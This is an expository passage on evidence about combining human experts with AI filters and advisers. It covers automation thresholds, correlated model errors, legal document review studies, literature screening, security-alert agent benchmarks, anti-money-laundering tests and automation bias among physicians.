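Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At *x* = 0.9, it answers "true" and is right 90% of the time. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing *x*. The firm should automate the case if the AI's accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*), and otherwise give it to a person.

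The shape of the curve *V* determines whether to show the advice. If equal numbers of statements are at 0.4 and 0.6, people who see the exact figures have an average accuracy of [*V*(0.4) + *V*(0.6)] / 2, while people who learn only that the average is 0.5 have an accuracy of *V*(0.5). If the curve is convex (bends upwards), people who see the exact figures are at least as accurate. The curve could bend the other way if confident advice made people stop looking for evidence.

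A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI after seeing its probability, since they could copy it. So in this model, automation improves accuracy only because people use advice badly.

To measure the curve, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 members of the public to judge 30 statements each from a database of claims about Wikipedia content. Participants saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They got 73.5% right, about the same as the AI's 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%.

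The researchers used the curve to predict accuracy under five policies, then tested all five on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
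| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI's advice helped when people decided every case, but it made no detectable difference once the AI handled the cases it was confident about and left people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the poor use of advice to participants' overconfidence in their own research. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI would add 0.1 points.

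A bank could not copy these thresholds. The participants were not experts, about two-thirds of the statements were true, and a mistake in either direction counted the same. A compliance officer looks for rare cases in which the two kinds of mistake cause very unequal losses, and may have information about the customer that the software lacks. But the bank could measure its own curve by recording how often its analysts are right at each score they see.

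The August 2026 version of the paper estimates results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The AI alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. If people see its probabilities and judge every statement themselves, predicted accuracy falls to 83.0%. The best mix reaches a predicted 86.7% and gives people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% under GPT-4o. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as the original participants responded to GPT-4o's.

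### What an expert can add

An expert can improve on software by knowing something it does not, such as that the restaurant's card machine broke.

An expert can also help if her mistakes differ from the software's. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 of 100 alerts. One analyst is wrong about 15, including all 10 that the software gets wrong. Another is wrong about 20, but the software gets only two of those wrong. The second analyst is less accurate overall but a much better check on the software, provided the bank can tell when to side with her.

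A person who has the same evidence as an AI can go wrong by counting it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. For example, an analyst starts with a 10% suspicion that a customer is laundering money, or odds of 1 to 9. She sees a pattern of cash deposits that is three times as likely if the customer is laundering money as if he isn't, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The software then flags the customer because of the same deposits. If she treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength, she triples the odds again and reaches 50%, although she has learned nothing new.

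In this model, the benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from misusing it. When the overlap is small, even people who use the advice imperfectly gain from it. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. When the overlap is large, advice is never the best option. People should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option in all three cases if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This assumes people keep double-counting, which training or a different screen might change.

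### Why a second model can be a weak check

A bank might have a second model read the 979,120 messages that the first did not flag. If the second model also has 90% recall and its misses are independent of the first model's, it will find 90 of the 100 missed messages. If the two models' misses are correlated, it finds fewer. With a miss rate *m* and a correlation *ρ*, the share of relevant messages that both miss is

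*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Of the 1,000 relevant messages, the first model misses 100. If the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.21, the second model finds about 71 of those 100, and both miss the other 29. At a correlation of 0.8, the second model finds only about 18.

The figure of 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. The paper estimates that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for the effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), gives nearly the same answer. It also implies that judges with this correlation, however many there are, would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

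The overlap can be much greater on the errors that matter most, those the filter makes with high confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two cheaper classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, at grading work such as essays and chatbot replies. When a classifier was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for Jev and 86.5% for the Decider. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened about half the time. Passing uncertain cases from a classifier to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Many of the grades were subjective, so the human label may have been questionable for some of these shared errors.

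A more accurate second model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. A bank should therefore test a second model on the first model's known misses before relying on it, because the second model's overall accuracy does not show how many of those misses it would catch.

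### How trust changes the amount of checking

The product rule treats the expert's recall as fixed, but recall depends partly on how hard the expert looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who checks drafts that may contain an error.

In the model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find it. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes, and one that escapes costs *C* minutes later. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected trouble. At that point the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is

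*q*\* = *κ* / (*C* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*\* to begin with, checking isn't worthwhile. Otherwise the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*\*).

With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *C* = 600, *q*\* is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes and will find 92% of the errors. If the source improves to a 5% error rate, the reviewer should spend less time on each draft, and 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error. A better source therefore saves review time but doesn't lower the final error rate until it is good enough to use unchecked.

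If the reviewer believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%, they check for less than a minute and find only 15% of the errors. This appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but once escaped errors are counted, the firm loses 33.5 minutes compared with proper checking. If the reviewer instead overestimated the error rate by the same factor, the firm would lose only about seven minutes. These numbers depend on the assumed search curve, but Lijo proves that, in general, overrating the source never leads to more checking or fewer escaped errors.

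Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The model checked financial briefs containing nine figures each and could look up the original company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each escaped error as ten hours lost. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. The model let no errors through when its instructions gave the true rate. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

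The test supports the prediction that misplaced trust reduces checking, but it covered only one model, which was told its costs explicitly. It also contradicts part of the theory, because the model nearly always checked either everything or nothing instead of adjusting its effort gradually. Warning the model to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

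## Tests of filters against documents and alerts with known answers

The examples in the last section assumed that a filter finds 90% of the relevant messages. To measure how much real filters find, researchers run them on items whose correct answers are already known. They know the answers because an expert has read the items, or because they staged an attack or simulated a crime themselves. Lawyers have been running such tests for well over a decade.

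### Legal review from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Grossman and Cormack argued that lawyers working with software could find more relevant documents, with less effort, than lawyers who read everything. Their evidence came from a 2009 trial on 569,034 emails at the Text Retrieval Conference, a public series of tests of search technology. Only 0.6% of the emails were relevant to a typical legal request. Even so, Cormack and Grossman report in their 2026 paper that precision ranged from 67.3% (with 86.5% recall) to 88.4% (with 69.2% recall).

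Generative AI now competes with that kind of software. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of the two on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid-industry records. *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that a drug company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing its products. A memo that only discussed opioid sales did not count.

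For the generative workflow, one lawyer revised the instructions for Relativity's tool, aiR, 43 times over about 18 hours, then ran it once on the whole collection. For the older workflow, 24 junior lawyers spent about 1,123 hours reading 34,409 documents in the order set by Relativity's active-learning software. They then spent two more days on the 10,595 documents the software had ranked below its cutoff. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) adds that these lawyers, who worked for a review company, did not know they were in a study. Their results should resemble their ordinary work.

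A Redgrave lawyer who co-wrote the study then read 1,000 documents picked at random, without seeing either workflow's answers. He marked 73 as relevant, and those 73 became the answer key.

| | Generative tool | Junior lawyers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant in the sample of 1,000 | about 224 | about 120 |
| Found, of the expert's 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
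| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |

The recall intervals are wide because they rest on only 73 documents. To halve their width, the expert would have had to read about 4,000 documents instead of 1,000. The intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap in recall, though it could more easily explain the gap in precision. The intervals don't account for any documents the expert misread.

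Keeling, one of the study's authors, stresses in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's blog, that the generative workflow used about 98% fewer hours and still missed fewer relevant documents. He accepts that it flagged more irrelevant ones but argues that on high-stakes matters flagging more documents is often worth the extra reading. He blames the low precision of both workflows on the rarity of relevant documents, which made up 7.3% of the sample. But relevant emails were far rarer in the 2009 trial, and precision there was about twice as high, so the difficult legal standard seems a likelier cause.

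### Who had the last word

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis with Jeremy Pickens in October 2026. They object that the two recall figures measure different tasks. In the generative workflow, the software's label was final. In the older one, a document counted as found only if a junior lawyer also marked it relevant. Cormack and Grossman call a review "filtered" when people can discard what the software selects and "unfiltered" when they can't. (In this usage it is the people who do the filtering.)

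The junior lawyers eventually read all 45,004 documents, so a junior lawyer had opened and rejected each of the 26 relevant documents that their workflow missed. The 64% therefore measures how far those lawyers agreed with the expert, and we can learn very little from it about the software that chose their reading order. Redgrave's own paper, as quoted by Robinson, comes close to saying this when it calls the figure "not a property of the algorithm in isolation".

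The reanalysis gives recall for both tools with and without the human step:

| | Generative tool | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered: the software's selection stands | 88% | 97.2% |
| Filtered: junior lawyers can discard documents | 59.5% | 64% |

The product rule from the last section explains the drop. Dividing each tool's filtered figure by its unfiltered one gives the lawyers' recall on the documents that tool selected, about 68% for the generative tool and 66% for the older software. With either tool, the junior lawyers rejected about a third of the relevant documents it selected. The remaining gap between the tools in the filtered row is three or four documents out of 73.

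The older software reached 97.2% recall partly because it selected 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, while the generative tool flagged about 22%. Any method that selects three-quarters of a collection will have high recall, and Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the older software this way would probably cost too much. For a fairer comparison at equal numbers of documents, they plotted how many relevant documents each method had found at each point in its ranking. The older methods came within sampling error of the generative tool. Cormack and Grossman also trained S-CAL, the sampling method described earlier, on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels. It roughly matched the generative tool at both of that tool's usable thresholds and ran in eight seconds once the documents were ready, a result that others should try to replicate.

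Human review also reduces the time saved. The junior lawyers took about two minutes per document, so having them read the roughly 10,000 documents that the generative tool flagged would have raised its workflow's time from 18 hours to nearly 350. That is still less than a third of the older workflow's time, but recall would have fallen from 88% to 59.5%. A firm that tells a court that lawyers checked every document before it went out can't also claim the 18 hours and the 88% recall.

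The Redgrave researchers had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026. Robinson reports that they are leaving an analysis of a manual review of the full collection for future work. This evidence does not seem to support their claim that generative AI outperforms the older software. It does support the narrower claim that one lawyer with a good set of instructions produced labels closer to the expert's than those of a team of 24.

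The review team did not know how much it was missing. According to Cameron, its standard check put recall at 100%, but that check sampled the documents the team had set aside and could not detect the lawyers' wrong rejections. People who perform such checks may also be less likely to mark a discarded document as relevant because they know that someone has already judged it irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists this bias among the problems with validation. Opponents in a lawsuit may never see the figures. Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* reports that a US judge refused in June 2026 to make LinkedIn disclose such figures without evidence of a specific deficiency.

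### When the answer key is one person's opinion

The Redgrave expert had originally marked the 151 close calls irrelevant, while the generative tool had marked them relevant. When he reread them, he changed 10 to relevant. Cameron points out that the expert's original answer key had therefore omitted at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

If the key is corrected, the tool's recall rises slightly, to 74 of 83, or 89%. It could hardly have fallen, because the expert reconsidered only documents where changing his mind would raise it. Nobody showed him arguments against the 73 documents he had accepted, or asked him to look again at documents that both he and the tool had rejected. The junior lawyers' recall on the corrected key could be from 57% to 69%, depending on how many of the ten added documents they had marked relevant.

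To measure disagreement between two reviewers, researchers often use overlap, also called the Jaccard index:

overlap = documents both mark relevant / documents at least one marks relevant

In the sample of 1,000, the expert marked 73 documents and the junior lawyers marked about 120, including 47 that the expert also marked. Together they marked about 146 different documents (73 + 120 − 47), so their overlap was 47/146, or about 0.32. The expert rejected about 61% of the documents the junior lawyers marked.

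An overlap of 0.32 is low but normal. Cormack and Grossman collect earlier results in which pairs of professional reviewers had overlaps between 0.158 and 0.350. In another study, a state archivist judged the same records twice, and his two sets of judgments had overlaps of 0.602 to 0.806.

These figures limit how well any filter can score. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and have an overlap of 0.35, they agree on about 52. A machine that copied the first reviewer perfectly would then have recall and precision of about 52% against the second reviewer's marks. A perfect copy of the archivist's first attempt would score only 75% to 89% against his second.

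The expert's overlap with the generative tool was 0.275 at the liberal threshold, which produced the 88% recall, and 0.421 at the strict one, which was higher than the junior lawyers' overlap with the expert. Some of that agreement may be because the lawyer who wrote the tool's instructions and the expert who graded it worked at the same firm and co-authored the study, whereas the junior lawyers worked for a different employer. The two colleagues may have read the legal standard in the same way. A better test would have several experts judge the same documents independently and would report the results against each of them.

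This case is also hard to generalise from because it covered one lawsuit, one review team and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. Cormack and Grossman also note that the press has written a lot about opioid litigation. A language model may have been trained on some of that coverage, and it would not have that help with a dispute the press had not covered.

### Screening research papers

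Academics who survey the research on a question face a similar filtering problem. They search databases, then read hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to discard papers that look irrelevant before reading the rest in full. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how people and language models screened 1,131 abstracts for a survey of what eye contact and other kinds of gaze mean in social life. Keywords are of little use in finding relevant papers on this topic, because researchers can track people's eyes without studying the social meaning of gaze.

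The lead reviewer screened all 1,131 abstracts. Four trained student assistants split the same abstracts among themselves, and three language models screened them in seven runs. The lead reviewer then read the full text of 859 papers and judged 316 of them eligible for the survey. For most of the workflows, the table shows recall on those 316 papers and the share of abstracts kept.

| Workflow | Abstracts kept | Recall |
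|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four assistants | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, in files of about 100 | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, same procedure repeated | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, all abstracts in one file | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3, in files of about 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1, in files of about 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |

The best GPT-5.4 runs performed about as well as the human reviewers, with much less labour. The lead reviewer spent 1,176 minutes reading abstracts, while each GPT-5.4 run with files of 100 abstracts needed roughly 12 to 24 minutes of human attention. But when the same model received all the abstracts in one file, it missed a third of the eligible papers. Gemini 3 also did worse with a single file. Figalová and colleagues did not design the study to isolate the cause, and newer versions of the models have since been released. A firm could still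 easily run into the same problem if it tested a model on small batches and then gave it large ones to save money.

The two matching GPT-5.4 runs had almost identical recall but kept different sets of eligible papers. They disagreed on whether to keep 94 abstracts, 29 of which were from eligible papers. If a bank's filter behaved like this, its monthly recall could look steady even though the suspicious customers an analyst saw depended on chance.

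Running the model twice and keeping anything that either run kept helped only a little. The first run missed 55 eligible papers and the second missed 54. If those misses had been independent, about nine papers would have escaped both runs. In fact 40 did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 in the formula from the last section. Pairing different reviewers worked much better:

| Keep an abstract if either would keep it | Abstracts kept | Recall |
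|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 again | 48.5% | 87.3% |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 57.3% | 97.2% |
| Lead reviewer and assistants | 57.2% | 98.1% |

A person and a model together did almost as well as two sets of people and left about the same amount of later reading. But the person still reads everything the model reads, so this design saves only the second person's time. A firm that bought the software because its staff could not read everything would not benefit.

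All these recall figures are probably too high. A paper could enter the answer key only if the lead reviewer, the assistants or one of two chosen model runs had kept its abstract. All four rejected 209 abstracts, so nobody read those papers in full, and any eligible ones among them don't lower the recall figures. A later run kept 13 of the 209, and on a second look two of those deserved a full reading. The key may also be biased towards the lead reviewer, who both screened the abstracts and judged the full papers. Only one workflow found each of seven eligible papers, and for six of them it was the lead reviewer's.

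### Security alerts that an agent must investigate

Document reviewers can usually decide from the page, but security analysts often have to investigate first, because one failed login or rejected web request means little until someone looks at what else happened on the network. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test for AI agents that do this investigating. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through a standard monitoring system. The recording included a staged attack, so they knew which alerts it had caused. Each agent received one alert at a time, with no other evidence, and could search the logs before closing the alert or escalating it to an analyst.

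The attack produced 225 of the 1,247 alerts. The researchers tried five standard ways of organising an agent. The simplest made a few searches and answered. One chose each search based on the last result, another took a majority vote among several investigations, and two reviewed their own conclusions before finishing. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The five escalated between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts.

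Many of the misses followed a search that found nothing. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. When searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

Agents made more wrong decisions when they were asked to check their own work. One of the self-reviewing designs corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong. Tsegai and colleagues found that the agents often reinterpreted the evidence they had already collected instead of fetching more. The agents also took no more care over closing an alert than over escalating it to an analyst, who may never see a closed alert. They ran about as many searches in both cases, and four of the five designs had retrieved fewer records when they closed an alert.

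The researchers then built a system called AIDA to address these failures. It divides the work among four agents:

1. The first decides what evidence the alert calls for.
2. The second runs the searches and records the results in a log that no agent can alter afterwards.
3. Once the first agent has committed itself to a proposed decision, a third looks for contradictions and gaps, working separately so that it does not inherit the first agent's reasoning.
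4. The fourth weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one, and can order another round of searches.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, more than the standard designs did, but 18.0% of all alerts were attacks, and only about 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. The fourth agent corrected 31 wrong proposals without reversing a right one, so a second opinion can help if it comes from a separate agent that can require new evidence. AIDA did nearly as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small, freely available model.

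These results depend heavily on the sample. The researchers used one of eight attack scenarios, chosen because it produced the fewest alerts, which made repeated runs affordable. Two detection rules, both triggered when a web server rejects a malformed request, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have outperformed AIDA without any AI by escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest, missing only five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. This approach would fail on a live network, where harmless programs also send malformed requests. But the test cannot show how well AIDA would distinguish those requests from attacks, because the sample contains no harmless alerts of that type.

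The sample's makeup also makes the most serious misses easy to overlook. Only two of the 225 attack alerts came from the stage when the intruder tried to gain administrator privileges, so a system that missed both and caught everything else would have a miss rate under 1%. Because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, its 3.1% is likely to be better than its result on a new attack.

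The test had a much higher proportion of real attacks than most security teams see. With AIDA's false alarm rate of about 1.2%, a team with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, would receive about 117 false alarms and nine or ten alerts from real attacks. One in 13 escalated alerts would be real, compared with 19 in 20 in the test.

### Simulated launderers and past decisions

Banks rarely share customers' transactions, so researchers who study money laundering often use invented ones. Torres and colleagues tested their 2026 language-model system on public synthetic data, some of which came as ready-made alerts and transactions. Simulators can also generate payments and add laundering patterns to them. They compared the system with fixed rules, with machine-learning models that used tables of transactions or networks of who paid whom, and with simpler versions of itself. One simpler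 version had no access to retrieved evidence, and another retrieved evidence but lacked the checks on explanations described earlier.

The full system had the best overall results. Its PR-AUC, which averages precision over every level of recall, was 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this measure, and a random one scores about the base rate. Its F1 score on the decision to escalate was 0.62. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

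*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 of 0.62 could mean 62% recall with 62% precision, or 90% recall with 47% precision. The first system would miss nearly four in ten of the cases that deserve escalation, and the second only one in ten, so a compliance officer should ask for recall and precision separately. In both cases, 0.62 is well short of what a bank would need before letting the system close alerts unchecked.

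The correct answers in simulated data are beyond dispute because whoever ran the simulation planted the crimes. But the data includes only the laundering schemes its designers thought of, so it can't show whether a filter would catch a new one. It may also omit innocent customers who look suspicious, such as a restaurateur who deposits more cash than usual because his card machine broke.

A vendor's test avoids this problem by using real alerts, but it has a different one. FinTech Global's *Hawk's AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews* reports that Alviere, a financial company, ran an agent from the software firm Hawk on alerts that its own analysts had already decided. The agent escalated every alert the analysts had confirmed as suspicious and recommended closing 98% of those they had judged false alarms.

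If 950 of every 1,000 alerts are false, such an agent would close 931 and leave only 69 for people to review. But the score measures agreement with Alviere's analysts. If an analyst had wrongly cleared a launderer, an agent that made the same mistake would be marked correct, and one that caught the launderer would be marked wrong unless somebody reopened the case. This may have happened, because FinTech Global also reports that the agent found several additional cases that looked suspicious. In one, a $500 transfer led back to an account that collected cash and spread it through a wider network.

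The article does not say how many confirmed cases the agent escalated. The number matters because an agent that catches all of *n* cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. With 100 cases, the limit is 3%. With ten, the approximation is rough, and an exact calculation gives 26%.

### Rare cases and real reviewers

The same arithmetic makes it hard to test any filter on rare events. To show that a filter misses fewer than 1% of relevant items, a firm needs to test it on about 300 relevant items and find no misses. If one message in a thousand is relevant, the firm would have to sample about 300,000 messages at random to get that many. An expert working at the lead reviewer's pace in the screening study, about a minute per abstract, would need some 5,200 hours to label them.

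Testers therefore tend to use collections with an unusually high share of relevant items, as in ALERT-BENCH, or to choose examples by hand. Both methods make recall easier to measure for familiar cases, but cases that have happened once or never provide too few real examples to test. A bank can invent some, but the results will then depend as much on how well it imagined those cases as on the software.

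An answer key also works only for questions with short answers. Redgrave's study tested yes-or-no labels. Cameron notes that the same software can write summaries and chronologies, which lawyers already use in live cases without comparable evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why such evidence is hard to produce. Each generated document is unique, so there is no stable set of right answers for repeated trials, and checking one can take as much work as writing it. An error rate may also be the wrong measure, because an invented citation in a court filing is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents. The same problem affects an agent that writes up a bank alert. A test can score its recommendation to close the case, but the analyst relies on the paragraph explaining that recommendation.

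In most of these tests, an item counted as found once the software flagged it, but in a firm a person still has to recognise it. If security analysts recognised only two-thirds of the attacks that AIDA escalated, as Redgrave's junior lawyers did with the relevant documents their software selected, overall recall would be about 65%, not 96.9%. The analysts might do much better, because they would see AIDA's evidence. They might also do worse on the attacks it had closed, if they trusted it enough to stop checking closed alerts. Apart from the Redgrave expert's second look at 151 documents, none of these tests measured what people did after seeing the software's answer.

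## Experiments on experts who review AI advice

Seeing the software's verdict may change how a reviewer judges a case. Researchers measure this effect by having some people decide cases alone and others with an AI's advice. The more useful experiments also score the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, dating from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI advice did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

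### Two ways to score a team

Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over people alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both people and AI "synergy". They illustrate the difference with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people from the same pool two tasks in which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
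| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people were 14 points more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. The AI would therefore help a firm that must keep a person in the process, but a firm that could let the software decide would get better results without the person. With the birds, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

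To combine results from such different tasks, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The teams did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the teams did slightly worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second comparison is slightly biased against the teams, because whichever side scored higher in a given experiment may have been partly lucky.

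Human-AI teams beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it. That would explain the results for the birds and the hotel reviews, though the experiments did not test it directly.

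The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and may have done better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, which could be chance). Deciding whether to report a customer belongs to the first type. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in a bank. Only three experiments assigned people and software separate parts of the work in advance, so the 2024 analysis provides little evidence about that alternative.

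Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. Its October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

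### Participants who never learned whether they were right

Participants in these experiments mostly couldn't learn where the AI goes wrong, the way someone who works with a tool for a year can. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. They found that a typical experiment lasted one session, had about 30 cases, offered no practice and never told participants which of their answers were correct.

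Ten of the 74 papers included feedback of this kind. With it, teams did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice. Teams with feedback did better (*g* = 0.30), though this figure is still uncertain, while teams without it did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how much to believe them.

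This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. Feedback is also hard to arrange in the work this reference describes. A compliance officer who closes an alert may never learn whether the customer was laundering money, although a lawyer can ask a senior colleague to check a document the same day. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback interferes with learning.

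### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Firms keep an expert largely to catch the software's mistakes. It is hard to tell how well experts do this from results averaged over good and bad advice, so some researchers have planted mistakes in the advice.

*Automation bias* covers two kinds of error: following wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (omission). The medical trials mostly study errors of commission.

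*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
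|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap arose because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays with advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice in two of the eight cases. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, and its supposed source made no detectable difference. If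 that carries over to a bank, an analyst's wrong recommendation can mislead an officer just as the software's can mislead the analyst.

The radiologists rated advice lower when they believed an AI had produced it, yet they followed it just as much. Asking reviewers how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out how they use it. Individuals also differed widely on the two cases with wrong advice, with about 28% of the radiologists getting both wrong and another 28% getting both right. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

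Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make it more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on such models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left the recommendations unaltered for the other half.

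Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave the first group an average of 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all cases, including three in which the second group received sound advice. If physicians in both groups did equally well on those three, each wrong recommendation lowered scores on its case by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which would put the loss near 40 points among those who did.

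The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians would have done better without it. Suppose ChatGPT's real error rate were one case in 20. A loss of 28 points on that case would lower average accuracy by 1.4 points, and small gains on the other 19 could easily offset that. But those gains would not help a firm that relies on its expert to catch the one error.

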